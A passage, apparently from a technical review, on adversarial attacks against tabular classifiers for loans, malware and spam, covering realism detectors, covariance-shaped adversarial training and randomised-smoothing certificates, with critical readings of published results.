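A classifier trained to tell records from random noise estimates density poorly when there are many features. If the noise ran from −12 to 12 on each of HELOC's 23 standardised features, and most records lay between −3 and 3, only about one noise point in 70 trillion would fall within that narrower range on every feature. The classifier would then learn almost nothing about where the data end. Among the four real data sets in the comparison, HELOC has the most features and gained the least from the density term, with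 75.7 percent with it and 71.8 percent without. Tan and colleagues say that scaling the score to very high-dimensional data is difficult.

Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data in many small steps, can also generate counterfactual records. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tests one such model on four tabular data sets.

### Using one model to guide and another to check

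Evaluating a record's realism with the model that guided the attack is circular. The search looks for records that the model rates as realistic, including some that are less realistic than their scores suggest. A second detector may rate those records more accurately.

Wielopolski and colleagues scored every method's results with the flow, LOF and an isolation forest, which makes their comparison unusually clear. An isolation forest splits the data at random, one feature at a time, and counts how many splits it takes to separate a record from the rest. Outliers need few splits, and records that score above 0 are classed as normal. The table shows their results for HELOC with a logistic regression.

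| How the method finds a record | Passes the flow's threshold | Average LOF | Average isolation-forest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by the flow | 100% | 65 million | 0.07 |
| Merges features of real cases | 54% | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| Moves towards typical cases of the class | 29% | 35 million | 0.04 |
| Uses an autoencoder to stay near the data | 7% | 250 million | 0.02 |
| Makes the smallest change | 0% | 265 million | 0.03 |

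The flow-guided records all pass the flow's own threshold. They also look normal under the isolation forest, but their average LOF is very high. The records with the smallest changes all fail the flow's test, even though their average isolation-forest score is normal. This may be because the forest splits on one feature at a time and so easily misses a broken correlation.

The huge LOF values probably exaggerate the problem. If several stored records are identical, the distances between them are zero and their local density is infinite. Software commonly adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and a record next to such duplicates can then have an LOF in the billions. One such score in a hundred would put the average in the tens of millions. With another classifier, the flow-guided records for HELOC had an average LOF of only 1.08, which also suggests that a few extreme scores produced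 the huge averages. Medians, or the share of records above a cut-off, would have been more informative.

A perfect pass rate isn't ideal either, because the threshold is the median density of the training records and about half of all real records fail it. The 54 percent for merged cases is close to the rate for real records. The flow-guided method never produces records from the sparser half of the data, so a large batch of its records might stand out as too typical.

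The results of He and colleagues are harder to interpret because the same autoencoder guides the attack and supplies the codes for the outlier test. The attack minimises the length of Δz, the change to the code, which limits how far the code can move from an ordinary starting point. According to the printed formula, the test measures z + Δz, the code before decoding. But a bank would receive the decoded record, and encoding that record again could give a different code.

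An autoencoder may also give an unusual record an ordinary code. On Electricity, the test found no outliers among successful FGSM records, while TabAttackBench reported outlier rates of 64 to 100 percent for FGSM on the original features. Different attack budgets may explain the gap. TabAttackBench allowed changes of 0.3 of a feature's range. He et al. describe their budget of 0.5 as half the range, but they also say they standardised the features, which would make it half a standard deviation and usually a much smaller change. Running both tests on the same attacked records would show whether the tests themselves disagree.

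Such cross-checks are easy to add. *P2CE* (2026) tests each counterfactual with an isolation forest during the search, and notes that LOF or an autoencoder could replace it. A researcher could guide an attack with one of these detectors and evaluate it with the others, after setting each cut-off on held-out real records. The important figure would be the share of attacked records that pass all the tests, since separate averages can hide that the detectors reject different records.

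An attacker may also be able to run these checks. Tabular foundation models predict a label for a new record from labelled examples supplied with it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who can read the model's weights and those examples. Such an attacker could use the examples to compute a kernel density or an LOF, and discard any record that looked unusual before submitting it.

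Detectors can all agree and still be wrong about people who are rare in the data. Tan and colleagues warn that some meaningful cases are uncommon and that historical data may contain few members of some groups. An honest applicant from such a group can have a record with lower density than a carefully attacked one. Tan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for rare cases and relevant subgroups.

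## Training and certifying classifiers against covariance-shaped perturbations

A bank or an antivirus company studies attacks mainly because it wants a classifier that withstands them. The usual method is adversarial training, which attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to get the attacked records right. It looks for the classifier parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training records, of

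max L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ in Δ

where L is the loss and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. The attacked records don't have to be realistic. If training on an ellipsoid makes the classifier resist real attacks, the ellipsoid has done its job, even if it contains records that could never exist.

### Training on ellipsoids

In 2021, Erdemir and colleagues tested this on Windows malware, PDF malware, loan applications and Twitter spam. They trained neural networks with several versions of their constraint ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, including a plain L2 ball, which they call uniform. During training they perturbed only the class an adversary would want to disguise, such as malicious files or bad borrowers, and left a tenth of that class unaltered to protect accuracy on clean records.

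The same ε allows different amounts of change under different shapes, so the researchers chose a separate ε for each shape so that the perturbations had roughly the same average Euclidean length. They then tested the networks on attacks designed by others. The Windows attacks add bytes to program files, and the PDF attack, EvadeML, can add, remove and swap objects. The loan test used 155 applications altered by LowProFool, and the spam attack uses a simple local approximation of the classifier to decide what to change.

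The table gives the percentage of attacked records that the classifier still flagged. "Benign class" means the class the attacker wants to join.

| Test | Average length of δ | Ordinary training | Uniform | Full covariance | Benign-class covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1 | 87.4 | – | 92.9 |
| Twitter spam | 0.3 | 17.5 | 58.3 | 69.4 | 67.9 |
| German Credit | 1 | 60 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
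| Windows malware | 25 | 73 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 89.0 |

Most of the protection comes from adversarial training itself, whatever the shape of the perturbations. Shaping them with the covariance matrix adds 5.5 points on PDF malware. This is the most convincing of the gains because accuracy on clean files was also slightly higher (97.83 against 97.64 percent).

The German Credit result is uninformative because a difference of 0.4 points is less than one of the 155 applications. In the supplementary results, both covariance-trained networks also classified only 65 percent of unaltered applicants correctly, while approving everyone would be correct about 70 percent of the time.

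On Twitter, the 11-point lead in the table is real but not typical, because the size of the advantage depends on the length at which the methods are compared. At 0.7, uniform training reached 89.6 percent, about level with the full covariance (89.8) and ahead of the benign-class version (89.1), although the paper states that non-uniform perturbations won at every length. Clean accuracy is a more useful basis for comparison than Euclidean length, since a defender's concern is mistakes on ordinary users. Uniform training at length 0.7 and full-covariance training at length 0.5 both had a clean accuracy of 91.1 percent, and uniform training did better, with 89.6 percent against 85.3. At a clean accuracy of 90.5 percent, the full covariance did better, with 89.8 percent against 87.3.

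Clean accuracy also matters because the tests attack only records that the classifier should flag, so a classifier that flagged every record would score 100 percent on them.

Erdemir and colleagues also ran plain L2 attacks on the spam detector. With training perturbations averaging 0.3 in length for both methods and an attack budget of 0.5, uniform training stopped 30.5 percent of attacks and benign-class training 61.8 percent, even though uniform training uses exactly this kind of perturbation. This is partly because the ellipsoid in benign-class training allows some perturbations much longer than 0.3, which prepare the network for larger attacks. When the researchers also capped the Euclidean length of each perturbation, benign-class training stopped only 47.9 percent.

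That is still well above 30.5, even though uniform training also allowed every perturbation in the capped version. A thorough search of the larger set should prepare the network at least as well. So some of the gain may come from how the search and training happened to go rather than from the ellipsoid's fit to the data.

### Correlation against feasibility

On Windows malware, the best defence perturbed only the features that the attacks change, without using a covariance matrix. The attacks add bytes to a file, which affects only three groups of EMBER's 2,381 features: a histogram of byte values, a histogram that combines byte values with entropy, and a description of the file's sections. Erdemir and colleagues trained a network with perturbations to these three groups. With perturbations of length 25, the network stopped 95.8 percent of attacks, 7.4 points more than with uniform training.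 Training with the benign-class covariance improved on uniform training by 0.6 points.

The gap was widest for an attack that keeps adding bytes until a neural network's score drops. Of every 1,000 files, 233 got past the uniform network, 210 past the benign-class network, and 25 past the network trained on the changeable features.

One reason is that, for the same total length, the mask puts the whole perturbation into features that the attacker uses, while the L2 ball also puts some of it into other features. Simply enlarging the ball didn't help, since uniform training peaked at 90.2 percent at length 18 and fell to 88.4 percent at length 25.

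There is probably a second reason, and it is a bigger problem for the Mahalanobis distance. Correlations describe how features differ from one program to the next, but an attacker who pads a single file changes its byte counts and leaves its list of imported functions as it was. If byte counts and imports are correlated, the ellipsoid allows little of that change. At a correlation of 0.95, a feature can move only 31 percent as far with the other held fixed as it could if both moved. Training on the ellipsoid therefore prepares a classifier least for one-sided changes, which are often the easiest to make. Perturbations that respect correlations may be more plausible but harder for an attacker to carry out.

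The comparison somewhat favors the mask, since Erdemir and colleagues chose it with the test attacks in mind and describe it as best-case expert knowledge. The mask would not cover an attack that added imported functions. When nobody knows what attackers will change, a covariance matrix is a reasonable default. For most lengths, the benign-class version came closest to the mask.

An obvious next step is to combine the Mahalanobis limit with frozen features. Setting δ to zero for the frozen features and keeping the full Σ⁻¹ would still penalise changes that break correlations with those features. Computing the covariance from the changeable columns alone would remove that penalty, and so suits padding attacks better.

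*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) gives evidence that the mask matters. In the paper, a feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. Training against ordinary feature-space attacks sometimes left classifiers poorly protected against real ones, and holding the conserved features fixed during training corrected much of this weakness. A standard statistical feature-selection method failed to identify the conserved features. A covariance matrix is unlikely to do better, because a feature can vary widely across programs and still be essential to a particular one.

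### When unrealistic training helps against real attacks

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether unrealistic examples can replace realistic ones in training. This would save a lot of time, because on Windows malware the realistic attack AIMED took 45 seconds per example, while the unrealistic attack PGD took 0.002 seconds. The table gives the percentage of realistic attacks that each classifier resisted.

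| Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on PGD | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FENCE, on Neris botnet traffic | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| AIMED, on Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

Training on PGD records gave complete protection for botnet traffic, even though none of those records obeyed the rules between features. On malware, PGD records gave almost no protection, and increasing their number from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Training on MoEvA2 examples, which obeyed every rule the researchers had written down, left the malware detector slightly worse off, at 75.75 percent. So obeying the known rules was neither necessary nor sufficient for a training example to be useful.

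Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction and size of the changes and to which features changed. For botnets, PGD and FENCE moved records in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions, 0 means a right angle). On the Neris data, both attacks also changed the same feature most, the bytes sent from port 443. For malware, the cosine similarity between PGD and AIMED was 0.39. AIMED moved files about 42 times the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless file, while PGD moved them 0.02 times that distance. This gap makes it hard to tell how much direction contributed. The malware detector was a random forest, so the PGD examples had to come from a separate neural network, which also complicates the comparison.

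These findings suggest that researchers can check an ellipsoid with little effort before training on it, by measuring the angle between the perturbations from a few real attacks and the Mahalanobis perturbations for the same records. Erdemir and colleagues compared the lengths of their perturbations, but lengths don't show whether the perturbations point in similar directions.

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, 2022) found that Android malware classifiers retrained on feature-space attacks were less effective, or completely ineffective, against attacks that change the app itself. The gap between retraining on feature-space attacks and retraining on attacks that change the app reached 96 percent. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) had already reported that modified real apps could evade Sec-SVM, a detector hardened in feature space. The PDF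 result above suggests the opposite, so whether feature-space hardening protects against real attacks depends on the case.

Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network on loans and similar tables with plain L2 perturbations, then tested them with CAA, their attack that keeps altered records within the data's rules. On Lending Club, this training raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 63.0 percent for one network and from 2.4 to 10.4 percent for another. But TabNet's accuracy on the unaltered loans that it should reject fell from 67.4 percent to zero. On phishing addresses, TabNet's accuracy rose from 93.4 to 99.5 percent without an attack and from 11.0 to 91.8 percent under attack. These figures cover only the class that a classifier should flag, so the rise may come partly from TabNet flagging more harmless addresses too.

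Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, go further, concluding that malware detectors should train on the changes attackers can actually make, and possibly only on those. Their method applies such changes to reports of a program's behaviour. On a commercial antivirus model, a few rounds of retraining cut the attack's success rate from about 100 percent to about 0. They also point out that altered malware need not resemble the original. A limit with a small ε, whatever its shape, therefore leaves out feasible attacks.

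But this training requires the defender to guess which changes the attacker can make. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that the protection shrinks as attackers gain app modifications that the training didn't include. Training can even make a classifier more vulnerable to an unfamiliar attack. In Erdemir and colleagues' Windows tests, padding files with zeros got 35 in 1,000 past the ordinary network, but 51 past the uniform one and 56 past the benign-class one at length 25.

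Current benchmarks for tabular data don't test whether covariance-based training is worthwhile. He and colleagues designed TabAttackBench to compare attacks. AURORA, an open-source tool that Silva and colleagues released in 2026, does score classifiers, and gives less weight to attacked records that are far from the original. Its distance adds a scaled Euclidean distance for numerical features to the number of one-hot columns that differ, so it ignores correlations. A record keeps its full weight up to the threshold

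2C + Σⱼ |median(Xⱼ)|

where C is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. This is very lenient when there are many categories. Take a table with 15 categorical and 5 numerical features, the latter scaled from 0 to 1. The threshold is at least 30. An attacker who replaced every value in the record would reach a distance of at most 30 + √5, or 32.2, and by the printed formula the result would keep at least 93 percent of its weight.

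### Certifying an ellipsoid

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a given region changes the prediction, whereas tests can show only that particular attacks failed. Erdemir and colleagues adapted two methods of producing certificates.

The first method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It replaces each unit with straight-line bounds and computes a lower limit on how far the true class's score exceeds the other's for every perturbation in the region. If the limit is positive, the record is certified. Because the bounds are conservative, a record can fail this test even when no perturbation in the region would change its predicted class.

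The second, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the record, adds random noise to each, classifies them, and returns the most common class. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not the original. For two classes and Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, whitening gives the certified region in three steps.

1. Whiten every record with Σ. The noise then has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the perturbation has a Euclidean length of m = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).
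2. Suppose a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, belongs to class a. Of all classifiers with that share, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at a right angle to the perturbation, at a distance Φ⁻¹(p) from the record. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves this.) Φ⁻¹(p) is the normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.
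3. Moving the record by m towards that boundary lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − m), which stays above one half as long as m is less than Φ⁻¹(p).

The smoothed prediction therefore cannot change while

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified Mahalanobis radius is 1.28 if 90 percent of the copies agree and 2.33 if 99 percent agree. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) derives the same ellipsoid by bounding how fast the smoothed score can change.

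For a linear classifier, the certified radius is exact. If a record's score is s standard deviations from the threshold, then p = Φ(s) and the certified radius is s, which is also the smallest Mahalanobis budget at which an attack can change the record's predicted class.

Erdemir and colleagues give a different radius, the p-quantile of a chi distribution minus its median. The chi distribution describes the total length of the noise across all features, but the proof needs only the part of the noise along δ, which is normally distributed. The guarantee still holds despite this error, because the chi-based radius is never larger than the normal one, but it is looser than necessary. With the 31 features of the Twitter data and p = 0.9, the chi-based radius is 0.93 instead of 1.28.

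Sampling also limits the radius, because p is only an estimate. Even if the classifier gives all of 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the 99.9 percent lower confidence bound on p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8. This covers a switch between two equally common categories, at a distance of 2, but not a switch between categories with frequencies of 99 and 1 percent, at a distance of 10. Doubling the scale of the noise doubles the radius for a given p, but it also distorts the record more, which tends to lower p.

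### Comparing certificates of different shapes

Erdemir and colleagues smoothed two spam detectors with five kinds of noise. The table gives the percentage of records that received a certificate.

| Noise used to certify | Uniform training | Benign-class covariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50.96 | 61.8 |
| Pearson weights | 61.11 | 67.14 |
| Shapley weights | 64.24 | 71.25 |
| Full covariance | 65.72 | 85.34 |
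| Benign-class covariance | 66.45 | 90.11 |

Each row applies the same kind of noise to both detectors, so they can be compared within a row. The covariance-trained detector does better in every row, even with uniform noise. The region changes between rows, however, so a detector's higher rate in one row may only mean that the region there avoids the directions in which the detector is weak.

This happens, for example, with two standardised features whose correlation is 0.95. A circle of radius 1 around a record has the same area as an ellipse that extends 2.5 along the correlation and 0.4 against it. If the decision boundary crosses the ellipse's short axis at a right angle, 0.5 from the record, the classifier can be certified over the ellipse but not the circle. If the boundary instead crosses the long axis at a right angle, 1.5 from the record, it can be certified over the circle but not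 the ellipse. Neither certificate implies the other, and a bank would need to know which changes applicants make to choose between them.

The ReLU method has the same problem, and its stated region sizes are inconsistent with its results. For the uniformly trained detector, it certified 34.7 percent of 1,000 spammers against the L2 ball, 76.8 percent against the Pearson-weighted region and 80.2 percent against the full-covariance ellipsoid. The paper gives ε = 0.3 throughout. But the Pearson weights form a unit vector, so none exceeds 1, and at equal ε the weighted region contains the whole ball. Any proof for the weighted region would also cover the ball, so the weighted region's certification rate couldn't be higher than the ball's. The regions must have had different sizes from those stated, perhaps because the researchers again matched average lengths.

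Eiras and colleagues propose that one certificate is better than another only if its region contains the other's. In the two-feature example, an ellipse contains the unit circle only if its Mahalanobis radius is at least 4.47, and noise with covariance Σ could certify that radius only with p above 0.999996. Few ellipsoids will pass such a strict test, so Eiras and colleagues also compare volumes. Volume is easier to compute, but a region can gain volume by extending in directions that no attacker would use.

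Later work on shaped certificates has mostly concerned images and left out correlations. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gives each dimension its own noise variance and states the guarantee as an ordinary L2 radius. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers correlated noise, but they don't use the full covariance matrix because they consider it too computationally demanding. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so its matrix would have 22.7 billion entries. The matrix for the 31 Twitter features has only 961, so this objection hardly applies to a small table.

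In the theorem, Σ multiplies the noise, so it corresponds to a square root of the covariance matrix. Substituting the data's covariance matrix for Σ would certify the wrong ellipsoid.

Hong and colleagues also try using a network to tailor the noise to each record. They compute the noise from the clean record and then hold it fixed. A bank that receives an altered application never sees the clean version, so it would compute the noise from the altered one. That would produce a different smoothed classifier, which the proof doesn't cover. Using a single covariance matrix for the whole table avoids this problem.

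A certificate can also be based on the changes an attacker can make instead of a distance. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses monotonic detectors, whose score can only move one way as a feature increases. If an attacker can only add content, and additions never lower the malware score, a detected program stays detected however much the attacker adds. This guarantee needs no radius, but it requires features that added content can only move in one direction. Byte counts meet this requirement because padding a file never lowers them, but byte proportions do not, because padding raises some and lowers others.
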